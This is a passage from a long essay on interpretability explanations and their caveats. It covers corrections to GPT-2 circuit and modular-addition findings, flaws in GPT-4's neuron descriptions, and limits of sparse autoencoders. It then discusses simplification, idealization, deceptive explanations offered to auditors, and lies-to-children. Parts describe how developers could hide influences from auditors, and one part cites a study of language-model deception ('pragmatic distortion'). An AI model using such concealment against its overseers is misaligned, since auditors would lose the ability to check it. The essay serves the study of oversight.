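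Researchers still use the circuit as a reference point. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) studies GPT-2's mistakes on the same task, partly because its findings could be compared with the known circuit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer in which GPT-5 recited the circuit, including head numbers, but credited it to Anthropic instead of Wang and colleagues, who worked at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley. An AI auditor could therefore repeat a published explanation without finding any evidence for it in the model.

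### A clock, a pizza and a second correction

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied small networks that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Hours work the same way with 12: three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The researchers wrote that they "fully reverse engineer the algorithm". In their account, the network places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles. It does this on five circles at once, each with the numbers in a different order. The score for a candidate answer c is a weighted sum of one term per circle:

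cos(w(a + b − c))

w sets the spacing on that circle. Every term reaches its maximum when c is the right answer, and the terms tend to cancel when c is wrong. This formula explained 95 percent of the variation in the network's output scores. The network performed slightly better when the researchers removed everything from its outputs except the five circles' contribution.

Their main caveat was about scale, because they had studied small networks on a single simple task and the analysis had taken a lot of manual work. They were more confident within that task, and reported "broadly consistent" results for networks with other numbers of layers, amounts of training data and divisors.

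Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks with a divisor of 59. In a network with standard attention, they found the same method, which they called the clock. In a network with constant attention, which always draws equally on both inputs, the clock formula explained only about 75 percent of the variation. A different formula explained 99 percent:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

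The second method, the pizza, takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle instead of adding their angles. The midpoint's direction indicates the sum, but the signal weakens as the numbers get further apart. On a 12-hour clock face, the signal's strength is 1 for 3 + 3, about 0.26 for 10 + 3, and 0 for 1 + 7. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both the centre of the clock, so the method gives the same result for both pairs, although their sums are 8 and 10. The network compensates by using several circles. With only one, it got 33 percent of sums right, and with three it got 91 percent.

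Zhong and colleagues also trained many one-layer networks with different widths and attention strengths. Only 34 percent of those that learned the task met the researchers' test for a circular arrangement. Because of the caveat about scale, readers had reason to doubt the explanation for larger models and harder tasks, but the exceptions were in equally small networks doing the same task.

Two years later, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) questioned the correction itself. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argued that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one more general method, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, if a whole number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, because no other number in that range leaves both remainders.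 The networks do something similar, but less exactly. Each group of neurons favours a set of nearby candidates on its own circle, and the right answer is the one that all the groups favour.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. The two networks looked nearly identical inside, and both used midpoints. The paper concludes that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". Its proof assumes that first-layer neurons have a particular simple form, an assumption the researchers checked across many trained networks.

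If they are right, the 2023 account is correct about the circles but wrong about how the network combines the two numbers. A formula, like a substitute network, can match the original network's outputs while computing them differently. Researchers took the first correction as evidence that similar networks can learn entirely unrelated methods, which would make large models much harder to explain. An overseer who learns of a correction should therefore be almost as careful with it as with the original explanation.

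### Machine-written descriptions of neurons

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in the perceptron layers of a larger version of GPT-2. GPT-4 read texts that activated a neuron and wrote a short description of what they had in common. It then predicted the neuron's activity on other texts from the description alone, and the description's score was the correlation between predicted and real activity. OpenAI's announcement of the same title reported that the descriptions of more than 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, meaning that "according to GPT-4" they accounted for most of what strongly activated those neurons.

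OpenAI's announcement acknowledged that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than people's. Jeff Wu, one of the project's leaders, told the press that most of them "score quite poorly", as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Tool Attempts To Explain Language Models' Behaviors*. The warning also reached the public through The Independent's *ChatGPT creators try to use artificial intelligence to explain itself*, which mentioned "major problems" in its headline.

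*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested a sample of 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8, using newly written sentences for each. The neurons were active in 64 percent of the cases where their descriptions implied they should be, and the descriptions covered only half of the cases in which the neurons were active. One neuron labelled "days of the week" did not respond to "Thursday" but did respond to part of a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

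Explanations with these errors could still score highly because each score came from only ten text excerpts, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. If GPT-4 describes a neuron as responding to "2000 and 2001" when it responds only to "2000", the mistake lowers the score only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". That is very unlikely, so the description can score perfectly even though half of what it predicts is false.

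Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affected the model's answers in the way their descriptions implied. For example, they ran the prompt "The year after 2023 is" with a supposed "years" neuron set to the value it takes for the year 2000. If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001. On most tasks, changing the neurons that GPT-4 had matched to a concept had about as much effect as changing randomly chosen ones. Changing neurons described as representing numbers had somewhat more effect.

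OpenAI warned that most of the descriptions were poor, but Huang and colleagues found errors in the small group of high-scoring descriptions that the warning had seemed to exempt. The OpenAI team had noticed part of this problem. Its list of contributions credits Leo Gao with first noticing that descriptions were "overly broad", which is the fault in the "2000 and 2001" example. That remark would have helped readers of the high-scoring descriptions more than the warning did.

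### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It takes a list of activations, x, turns it into a much longer list of feature strengths, f, and uses f to build a copy of the original, x̂:

f = ReLU(Ex + e)

x̂ = Df + d

Training adjusts the tables E and D and the corrections e and d to minimise the squared error between x and x̂, plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the feature strengths. The penalty keeps most features at zero. The substitute networks used in attribution graphs are similar, but they are trained to predict a layer's output instead of copying activations.

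The penalty also makes the autoencoder understate how strongly features are active. If one feature is active with a true strength of 1, the autoencoder minimises (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the estimated strength is 0.9. In 2024 Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed a design that reduces such biases. They described sparse autoencoders in general as "an effective technique" for finding interpretable features. They had no headline score to support that description, because there was no full list of features to score the results against. In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had named scaling up sparse autoencoders as one of its two main goals.

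In March 2025 several of the same researchers published negative results. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tested whether the features were useful for a practical task, detecting prompts in which a user asks for something harmful. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts, then tested them on prompts from other sources that used unfamiliar tricks to get around safeguards. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's activations fitted to labelled examples, was nearly perfect on both sets. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training prompts. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap.

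A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's copy of the activations did much worse on the unfamiliar prompts than a probe trained on the original activations. The autoencoder had apparently discarded some of the information about harmful intent. A safety reviewer could not have learned of this loss from a list of the autoencoder's features.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to sparse autoencoders, since a linear probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, so an auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for can't train one. Sparse autoencoder features helped the researchers notice that harmful and harmless prompts in their data differed in irrelevant ways, such as ending in brackets, although they thought they could have found this by other means. They gave the method lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in it, though they didn't consider it useless.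 They were similarly doubtful about related methods, including the kind used for attribution graphs.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could match several apparent advantages of sparse autoencoders. In an informal account, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they wrote that they were "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared when they found stronger methods for comparison. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, showed that a feature for "Einstein" could be split further into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The features shown in a diagram of a network therefore depend partly on how many features the researchers decided to train.

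Sparse autoencoders are still widely used in late 2026, but the basic problem remains that there are no known true features to check them against. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore compares them with random baselines. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports features that duplicate one another or hide several meanings under one label. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites work on new uses in document retrieval and in filtering training data.

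In 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues set out to fix a technical problem within the method. The negative results concerned whether the method helps with practical tasks at all. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had not promised this when describing the method in their paper, but many researchers had hoped for it.

### How the caveats held up

| Case | Original claim | Main limit stated | Correction | Did the limit cover it? |
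|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a name | Wang and colleagues: the circuit keeps 87% of the model's preference | Some parts missing, with a worst gap of 3.09 out of 3.56 | Miller and colleagues: median well over 100% when testing connections; poor match on many prompts | Partly |
| Adding with remainders | Nanda and colleagues: the formula explains 95% of output variation | Small networks, one task | Zhong and colleagues: in a similar network, the formula explains 75% and a rival 99% | No |
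| Describing neurons | OpenAI: over 1,000 of 307,200 descriptions score at least 0.8 | Most descriptions score poorly | Huang and colleagues: high scorers are right 64% of the time and cover 50% of activity | Only for low scorers |
| Sparse autoencoders | Rajamanoharan and colleagues: "an effective technique", with no headline score | Biases caused by the training penalty | Smith and colleagues: extra training closes about half the gap to a simple probe | No |

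The specific caveats were more useful than the general ones, at least on the points they addressed. The worst-case gap that Wang and colleagues reported still holds, and it gave readers a good reason not to treat the circuit as the whole mechanism. The caveat about small networks is also still true, but it did not help readers anticipate the pizza algorithm.

The neuron descriptions show that detailed disclosure can mislead. Each description had its own score, which implied that the high-scoring ones were safe to use. A list of omissions under a diagram could similarly suggest that someone had checked every arrow not on the list. A developer can reduce this risk by saying how they looked for omissions and what their search would have missed. For the neuron scores, that would have meant explaining that ten excerpts rarely reveal when a description is too broad.

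Openly available materials probably did more than any caveat to expose the errors. Huang and colleagues worked from OpenAI's published descriptions, and the second correction to the explanation of addition relied on networks that Zhong and colleagues had put online.

The published responses were critical but friendly. Huang and colleagues called one of their findings "worrisome" and thanked two of the OpenAI researchers for their help. One of them, William Saunders, later co-wrote the paper that challenged the GPT-2 circuit. Neel Nanda led the original addition study and co-wrote both the 2024 paper on sparse autoencoders and the negative results. These papers contain no accusations that earlier researchers hid anything.

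These cases don't show that overseers would respond as calmly. The readers were fellow researchers, who expect corrections and sometimes build careers on making them. Nobody measured their trust before or after the corrections, and continued citation is a poor substitute, since researchers may keep using the GPT-2 circuit because it is convenient and well known. The four cases were also selected because someone corrected them, and they differ in too many other ways to show which kind of caveat works better. The stakes were lower for researchers, too. An auditor who had approved a model because of a neuron description that scored 0.8 would have had to reopen the decision, and explain it to others, after reading Huang and colleagues' results.

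## When a simplification is legitimate and when it deceives

The corrected explanations were all false or misleading in some respect, but so are most models that scientists rely on. Philosophers disagree about whether an explanation of a neural network can be false in the same harmless way. Their dispute began over systems that score loan applicants and defendants, so the arguments need some adapting before they apply to attribution graphs.

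### Rudin's objection

A black box is a model whose workings people can't follow, because it is too complicated or its owner keeps it secret. A common way to explain one is to build and study a simpler model that gives roughly the same outputs. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that such explanations "must be wrong". If the simple model reproduced everything the black box computes, nobody would need the black box. Since it doesn't, it must misrepresent the black box somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time, a user who can't tell which 10 percent is wrong has no good reason to trust any of it.

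Even a simple model whose outputs always match the original's can misrepresent how the original works. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated the scores with a simple model that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a simple model can use race to imitate a score that never takes race into account. Rudin would call such a model a summary of predictions, and reserve "explanation" for accounts of what the original computes.

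An explanation can also be accurate but leave out too much to be useful. Rudin's example is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that a network relied on. For one photograph of a dog, the map for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". A developer who shows only the map for the correct label gives overseers false confidence. An attribution graph for a correct answer carries a similar risk if nobody draws the graph for a wrong one.

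Rudin's remedy is to use models that people can read directly. A three-rule model based on age and the number of past crimes predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) proposes that nobody should use a black box for high-stakes decisions unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate. Babic and Cohen (2024) have similar doubts but reach a different legal conclusion. In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, they argue that current explanation methods are often not good enough to justify requiring them by law.

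No one has an interpretable substitute for a large language model, but a developer would struggle to prove that none could exist, so Rudin's policy might forbid using such models for high-stakes decisions. Where companies use them anyway, an overseer has to work with partial explanations or none.

### The gas law and the nitrogen model

The philosopher Fleisher replied to the objection in 2022. As Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, summarises the reply, these explanation methods resemble idealized scientific models. An idealization is an intentional distortion that scientists keep because it helps understanding. The standard example is the ideal gas law:

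PV = nRT

The ideal gas law relates a gas's pressure, volume, amount and temperature. It treats gas particles as if they never interact, which is false of every real gas, yet it helps explain why a balloon swells as it rises. Fleisher argues that a simple model of a neural network can help in the same ways, because people can follow it, it shows which factors made a difference, and it focuses on one causal pattern among many.

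This is a good answer to the claim that any false explanation is worthless. But it doesn't show that a particular explanation justifies the comparison with the gas law, and Sullivan notes that Fleisher didn't check whether existing methods justify it.

Sullivan checks them against an account by the philosopher Michael Strevens, known as minimalist idealization. A scientist may distort only what makes no difference to the outcome, so that whatever remains stands out as what does. The gas law passes because physicists can put the interactions back and see how little changes. For a fixed amount of gas (one mole), the fuller equation is:

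PV = RT(1 + B/V + C/V² + …)

B and C depend on the gas and its temperature. If B/V is −0.005 at ordinary pressure and the later terms are negligible, the ideal law is wrong by about half a percent. Compressing the gas to a fiftieth of its volume at the same temperature changes B/V to −0.25. The interactions now matter, and physicists use a different law. The fuller equation therefore shows that the ideal law's distortion is usually harmless, and at what point it begins to matter.

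Sullivan contrasts this with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution, which harms nature reserves. The model counted nitrogen from roads only up to 5 km away but followed nitrogen from farms much further. According to Sullivan, the limit reduced the computing needed, put too much of the blame on farms, and was later dropped.

Roest, van der Maas and colleagues (2021), in *Verkenning afstandsgrens project-specifieke depositieberekeningen*, a report from the Dutch public health institute that runs the model, describe the 5 km limit as a policy choice. It applied only to permits for individual projects, so it distorted how much deposition each new project was held responsible for. It did not affect the national totals, because the institute's national monitoring counted road traffic across the whole country.

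For permits, the distortion was large. The institute's figures for a low-level source show that a hectare 5 km away receives less than a thousandth of the nitrogen oxides that a hectare 50 metres away does. But the area grows quickly with distance, and only 6 percent of the nitrogen oxides settle within 5 km. The permit calculation ignored the tiny amounts on each hectare farther out, so it missed the other 94 percent.

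The question-and-answer sheet *Q&A besluit afstandsgrens 25 km* explains that the government's solution was to count every source up to 25 km. For farms, this made the calculation less complete than before. The government accepted responsibility for what falls beyond 25 km and promised separate measures for it. The same limit still affects pollutants differently, because ammonia, which livestock barns emit, settles sooner than nitrogen oxides. By 20 km, 27 percent of the ammonia has settled but only 11 percent of the nitrogen oxides.

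Roest and colleagues found no scientific grounds for any single cut-off. How much a model can safely leave out depends on the decision it supports. For example, a model used to divide responsibility between roads and farms has to leave out similar shares of both.

### Sullivan's four phases

Sullivan proposes evaluating an explanation in four phases: its purpose, the idealization practice behind it, the ideals and rules of that practice, and what the user sees. A simplification succeeds if it meets the standard for each phase and the phases fit together.

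Suppose a bank uses a language model to read loan applications and answer "approve" or "refuse". An auditor wants to know whether an applicant's district affects the decision, and the developer provides an attribution graph for one approved application.

The first step is to establish what the explanation is for. It might help someone understand the model, challenge a decision or get a better result next time. Advice to "pay off some debt and apply again" could be useful to a rejected applicant even if they were refused mainly because of something they can't change, such as their race. Sullivan accepts leaving that reason out as long as the applicant knows they are getting advice and not an account of how the model decided. The same advice would badly mislead an auditor.

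Winning trust is a problematic reason to simplify an explanation. It was the stated motive for LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model around a single decision, but later research found that LIME explanations could manipulate users' trust. Sullivan points out that trust only sometimes depends on understanding the reasons for a decision. Patients, for example, may accept a diagnosis they can't follow. Developers who aim for trust should therefore say whether they mean the kind that depends on understanding.

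The second phase concerns how a simplification is made and justified. Sullivan provisionally treats explanation methods as minimalist idealizations. Pruning an attribution graph fits that description, since researchers remove weak influences on the assumption that they don't matter. Freezing attention doesn't fit, because researchers do it to simplify the mathematics, not because they think attention is unimportant. Philosophers call this a Galilean idealization, a distortion that scientists usually hope to remove later. One graph can contain both kinds, so justifying the pruning doesn't justify freezing attention.

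In the third phase, the ideals are the values behind the method, here simplicity and picking out what made a difference. The rules turn those values into tests. Sullivan offers three:

| Test | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Map | The explanation gives the same output as the model for every input | ∀x b(x) = e(x) |
| Elimination | Removing any combination of supposedly irrelevant features leaves the model's output unchanged | ∀Y ⊂ I, b(X − Y) = b(X) |
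| Probabilistic | For every input, the chosen rule holds with a probability above a threshold | ∀x P(rule(x)) > t |

Here b is the black box, e is the explanation, x is an input, t is the threshold and ∀ means "for every". X is the full set of features, I is the set the explanation treats as irrelevant, and Y is any selection from I. Sullivan wrote these tests for methods that rank a model's inputs, such as income or age. For an attribution graph, X can stand for the nodes and I for the ones the developer pruned.

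### Testing one graph

The following numbers for the loan graph are invented. Each node raises or lowers the lead of "approve" over "refuse", and the model approves if the lead is above zero.

| Node | Effect on the lead | In the diagram? |
|---|---|---|
| Steady income | +3.0 | Yes |
| Low debt | +2.6 | Yes |
| Short credit history | −4.8 | Yes |
| Applicant's district | +0.7 | No |
| Long covering letter | +0.6 | No |
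| Spelling mistakes | −0.5 | No |
| Unusual job title | −0.4 | No |

The total is 1.2, so the model approves the loan. In absolute value, the three nodes in the diagram carry 10.4 of the 12.6 units of influence, or 83 percent, which is close to the usual pruning threshold.

On this application, the diagram agrees with the model, because its three nodes add up to 0.8 and also give "approve". The map test requires agreement on every application, and even that wouldn't rule out the problem Rudin saw in the model of COMPAS. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) adds that agreement with a network is different from agreement with the world. A diagram could match every decision the bank's model makes without showing whether approved applicants repay their loans.

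The auditor starts the elimination test by removing all four pruned nodes. The lead falls to 0.8, and the model still approves the loan. Removing the nodes one at a time gives leads of 0.5, 0.6, 1.7 and 1.6, so the model still approves the loan each time. But removing the district and the long letter together lowers the lead by 1.3, to −0.1, and the model refuses the loan. This is the only one of the 15 possible combinations that changes the decision, but the rule covers every combination, so the diagram fails.

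The combination matters in this case because it describes a plausible person. Someone with the same finances who lived in another district and wrote a shorter letter could lose both advantages and be refused. Requiring an explanation to hold for every such combination may still seem too strict, and Bushnaq and colleagues doubted that a useful explanation of a network has to.

Nobody could run the full test on a real graph. In the acronym example, tightening the pruning threshold from 0.95 to the default removed 181 nodes, which have about 3 × 10⁵⁴ possible combinations. Researchers have to search for harmful combinations, and a failed search doesn't prove that none exist. The invented graph also assumes that removing one node leaves the others unchanged. Real networks can compensate, as GPT-2's backup heads did, so a part can look unimportant in a removal test even though the model normally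 relies on it.

Suppose the auditor repeats the first step on 1,000 applications, removing the same four nodes each time, and the decision stays the same in 940. The diagram passes the probabilistic test at a threshold of 0.9 but fails at 0.95. Sullivan thinks even 0.8 may be too low to support a claim about what caused a decision. *Auditing local explanations is hard* proposes a similar measure for explanations that approximate a model around one input. The measure is how often the model's output differs from the approximation by more than a set amount.

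An average can hide the cases that matter most. Suppose 100 of the applications came from one district and accounted for 50 of the 60 changed decisions. The decision then stays the same in only half of the cases from that district, but in 98.9 percent of the others. Sullivan's formula requires the probability to exceed the threshold for every input. If the auditor estimates that probability separately for applicants from the district, the diagram fails at any threshold of 0.5 or above. As with the nitrogen limit, the omitted influences each look small but fall mostly on one side of the comparison.

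Sullivan suggests that a probabilistic test could suit people trying to remove bias from a model. The loan example suggests that this is safe only if they test each group separately. A diagram that passed the test for every district would still cover only loan decisions. Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that explaining a system piece by piece fails to show how it works as a whole, which people need to know to judge its safety.

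Sullivan found that existing methods did badly by these standards. In one comparison, the best method agreed with the black box only about 85 percent of the time. Other researchers built models in which they hid the most important input from both LIME and a related method, SHAP. Sullivan knew of no experiment that fully captured the elimination test, and concluded that these methods probably distort things that do make a difference.

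One remedy is to use several imperfect explanations together, as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds for different purposes. Attacks designed to fool LIME didn't work on SHAP, so using both gives some protection. But Sullivan warns that several explanations may confuse ordinary users and that nobody has a good rule for combining ones that conflict. Sullivan therefore thinks this remedy may be useful only to engineers auditing a model. Technical auditors do similar work, so it could suit them better than board members.

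### What the audience knows

The fourth phase is the hardest for schematic explanations to pass. Sullivan attributes the success of the gas law mainly to its audience, who generally know enough physics to understand "where the idealizations lie". But many people who receive explanations of AI systems don't know in any detail how machine learning works.

Mittelstadt and colleagues take a position between Rudin's and Fleisher's. They regard simplified models as useful to experts who know where the approximations fail, and to technicians with a clearly defined and tested task. The same models can mislead lay users who take them as descriptions of how the system works. They borrow the philosopher Mary Hesse's division of a model's properties into those known to match the real thing, those known not to match, and those nobody has checked. Attribution graphs usually show arrows in the same style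 whether or not researchers have tested them, so an overseer could reasonably ask for the tested ones in a different colour.

The gas law's main distortion is also easy to notice. Anyone who learns that the law treats particles as never interacting can see that this is false and ask when it matters. But a diagram gives no sign that a node has been pruned. The loan diagram omits the applicant's district, so the auditor has no reason to think about districts unless they were already considering them.

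Disclosure can fix this if it tells the overseer what the explanation can't be used for. If the developer wrote "this diagram shows the strongest influences on one decision and cannot be used to check for bias", the auditor would know to check for bias another way. The diagram would still fail the elimination test, but the developer would no longer be presenting it as evidence about bias. Sullivan makes the same allowance for advice to rejected applicants.

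A more general caveat can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose the developer truthfully writes, "The diagram accounts for 83 percent of the influence on this decision and omits four weaker factors." Most readers would conclude that the missing 17 percent is unimportant, and the precise figure makes it seem as though someone has checked. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a study of deception by language models, calls this kind of misleading communication "pragmatic distortion" and distinguishes it from fabrication and omission. Its examples include real citations used out of context and valid-looking arguments with hidden gaps.

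A better caveat would say that the diagram leaves out the applicant's district, and that removing the omitted nodes changed half of the decisions in one district. The developer would have had to compare districts to write this, and might not have thought to do so without knowing the auditor's question. Auditors therefore make useful disclosure more likely if they state their questions before the developer draws the diagram. But this also tells a dishonest developer what to hide, so auditors may want to withhold some questions.

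In *The Risk of Manipulation and Deception in sXAI*, a chapter on explanations that people reach by interacting with a system, Alpsancar and Klenk (2026) see promise in skilled users who bring a "healthy distrust". That attitude helps most when the overseer can act on it. A technical auditor with access to the model could remove the nodes left out of the explanation and see what changes, but a board member with a one-page diagram can only ask someone else to run that test.

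### Deception with and without intent

So far, the loan diagram could have misled the auditor without anyone intending it to. In *When Explanations Deceive*, Tekkesinoglu (2026) divides deceptive explanations into unintentional ones, which come from the limits of a method or from human factors such as cognitive biases, and intentional ones, which work through fabrication, concealment or manipulation. Tekkesinoglu adds a grey area, in which people knowingly ignore a method's limits or take advantage of them.

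Three developers could produce the same loan diagram. One uses the default pruning threshold and never learns that it removed the district node, which is unintentional deception. Another sees the node in the full graph and deletes it before the auditor arrives, which is concealment. A third knows from earlier work that default pruning tends to remove such nodes, and chooses it because nobody could object to a default. This third case is in the grey area, and a sentence saying that the diagram is incomplete would make that developer's choice easier to defend.

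Deception usually implies an intention to mislead, so calling the first case deception stretches the word. The broader use is useful in practice because the auditor's decision is equally wrong in all three cases, but it could lead people to treat an honest developer as a liar. When the omission comes to light, the auditor has reason to distrust the first developer's method, and also the honesty of the other two developers.

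An overseer can't tell from the diagram alone which developer drew it. Tekkesinoglu argues that exploiting known limits in this way erodes trust in explanations as a means of accountability, because auditors and regulators struggle to tell strategic misuse from a good-faith choice of method. An honest developer can therefore lose trust because others have misused the same tools.

Records of how the developer made the diagram would help the auditor. If the developer had fixed the pruning threshold before drawing any graphs and kept the unpruned versions, the auditor could check whether anyone removed the district by hand. The records would be less useful against the third developer, who followed the default throughout, because the auditor would need to know what that developer had learned from earlier graphs. Evidence of that is more likely to be in emails and internal test results than in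 the files behind the diagram.

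## Lies-to-children: what teaching shows about unlearning a simplification

Physicists who use the gas law know roughly where it fails, but students usually don't. Teachers simplify for them anyway, expecting a later course to correct the simplification. Students are therefore in a situation much like the overseer's, because they accept an explanation, rely on it for a while, and then learn what it left out or got wrong.

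### Where the idea comes from

The biologist Jack Cohen and the mathematician Ian Stewart first discussed lies-to-children in *The Collapse of Chaos* (1994). They treated these explanations as myths, which pass on a culture's knowledge in a form that is good enough but not completely true. In *Figments of Reality* (1997), they argued that any description a human mind can grasp must be some type of lie-to-children, which would include any attribution graph.

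The phrase reached a wider audience in *The Science of Discworld* (1999), which Cohen and Stewart wrote with the novelist Terry Pratchett. The book, as quoted in *Telling Lies to Children* (Kastens and Chayes, 2011), defines a lie-to-children as a false statement that still leads the child's mind towards a more accurate explanation, one the child can appreciate only if "primed with the lie".

The last condition rules out many simplifications. An auditor could understand the direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" without first believing that it doesn't exist, so a developer who leaves it out saves space but doesn't prepare the auditor for anything. The toy model that stores five features as a pentagon is more likely to meet the condition, because it is hard to picture thousands of features overlapping in a large model without first seeing a few overlap in a small one.

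The definition also assumes that someone will supply the better explanation. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quotes Pratchett's remark that university tutors begin by revealing that what their students believed is true only for a given value of "truth". The fan-written Discworld & Terry Pratchett Wiki entry *Lies-To-Children* likewise says, "There is always time to fill them in on the fine detail". But once an auditor has signed off on a model, it is too late for the missing detail to inform that decision.

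Some teachers state a simplification's limits before they teach it. In a lecture filmed in 1986, the computer scientist Gerald Sussman introduced the substitution model, a way of working out what a program will do by replacing the names in a procedure with values. If "square" means x × x, then the square of 5 becomes 5 × 5, or 25. Sussman told the class that whether the machine really worked this way was "completely irrelevant at this moment". He compared the model to the electrical law V = IR, which holds for a resistor until too much current destroys it.

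The substitution model breaks down once a program can change a stored value. Suppose a procedure adds 1 to a counter and returns the new total. The first call returns 1 and the second returns 2, but substitution gives the same answer for the same expression every time. Sussman didn't explain this at the start, but he told the students that the model would be accurate for most of what they would meet in the next few days, and that they would eventually have to give it up. That is much more useful than "this is incomplete", and Sussman could promise it because he knew how the machine worked and what the class would do next. A developer rarely knows as much about how a network works or what its overseers will do next.

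### Five criteria, applied to networks

Kastens, a geophysicist, and Chayes, her 15-year-old daughter, proposed five criteria for choosing the least harmful simplifications. They based the criteria on their own experience of teaching and being taught rather than on experiments.

Some teachers would rather leave something out than say something untrue. Telling a young child that the Moon causes the tides, without mentioning the Sun, is relatively harmless. But a harbour pilot needs to know about the Sun's effect. It is about half the Moon's, so in the simplest theory the tides are three times as large when the two act together (1 + 0.5) as when they act against each other (1 − 0.5). Toy models can also leave things out without saying anything untrue, as long as nobody assumes that what is true of them is true of a large model. An attribution graph mostly omits things, but it also misstates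 some, as the plain label "Texas" does.

A simplification is also worse if a later teacher has to undo it. Chayes's second-grade teacher told the class that you can't subtract a larger number from a smaller one, and another teacher would have to take that back when the class reached negative numbers. Kastens and Chayes want the next teacher to be able to say "there's more to it than that" instead of "that's not quite right". A developer can add the direct connection to the Dallas diagram without withdrawing any arrows, as long as nobody has claimed that the model gets to Austin only through Texas. The clock explanation of how small networks add is worse, because anyone who learned it may have to give up part of it.

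A simplification also causes trouble when a student spots a contradiction that the teacher can't explain. A teacher showed Chayes a prism and said that raindrops make rainbows in the same way. But if one prism makes one rainbow and two make two, why do countless raindrops make only one? The answer is that an observer sees each colour only from drops at a particular angle, but the teacher has to know this. Someone who checks the pentagon with a calculator will find that it understates a feature's strength, and the researchers can say exactly why. The addition graph is harder to defend, because the researchers' account doesn't predict the last digit produced in one of the suppression experiments.

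The fourth criterion is the hardest to meet when explaining a neural network. Teachers should know more than their students, know when they aren't telling the whole truth, and choose their simplifications deliberately. A physics teacher who leaves the Sun out of an explanation of the tides can meet this criterion much more easily, because the teacher knows what the Sun contributes. Developers know more than overseers, but some of the gaps in their diagrams, such as the error nodes, are also gaps in their own knowledge.

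An earth science teacher who commented on one of Kastens's posts described a closer parallel. Bald cypress trees growing in water send up woody "knees" from their roots, and the traditional explanation is that the knees supply the roots with oxygen. The teacher knew of no evidence for or against this, yet a member of the US National Academy of Sciences had presented it without qualification. Developers can at least avoid that mistake by marking which parts of a diagram are conjecture.

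Finally, Kastens and Chayes think it is better to plan the whole sequence. Education researchers call such a plan a learning progression. In one on the carbon cycle, students first think of a "vital force" that living things acquire, and they think about energy as scientists do only at the next level. The researchers know where the sequence should end, but nobody yet knows this for large networks. A developer could still plan a short sequence that starts an auditor on a toy model, moves on to the one-page diagram and the pruned graph behind it, and finishes with experiments that test the arrows. Sign-off would have to come after the last step, and a busy auditor may be tempted to stop at the second.

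### Objections, and what they rest on

Walsh and Currie (2015), in *Caricatures, Myths, and White Lies*, accept that teaching needs white lies but argue that some are never justified. Their example is the division of early modern philosophers into rationalists and empiricists, which still shapes most undergraduate courses on the period but fails to capture its intellectual history. Drawing on Strevens's account of idealization, they call a distortion a caricature if it improves students' understanding of the past or leaves it unharmed, and a myth if it damages that understanding. They reject myths even when these have other benefits, such as helping students learn philosophical methods.

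A philosophy lecturer might reply that most students will need the methods more than the history. This reply is weaker when it comes from a developer. Suppose a company shows its board the three-path diagram of addition because it is the easiest graph to learn from, and the board concludes that researchers can trace most of the model's behaviour this clearly. The board's improved ability to read graphs can't make up for its worse understanding of the model it is supposed to oversee.

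The objection most relevant to trust comes from Haroom Kharem and Genevieve Collura (2010), who wrote about bilingual classrooms. They asserted that when a lie-to-children comes to light, educators seem disingenuous and students respect them less. Charles Carrigan, a geoscience teacher who commented on the post by Kastens and Chayes, had seen a different reaction. His advanced students often complained that everything in the introductory class "was a lie!", and he thought they had made a great discovery about their own knowledge. Experiments in which people rate teachers who leave things out are better evidence than this assertion or anecdote.

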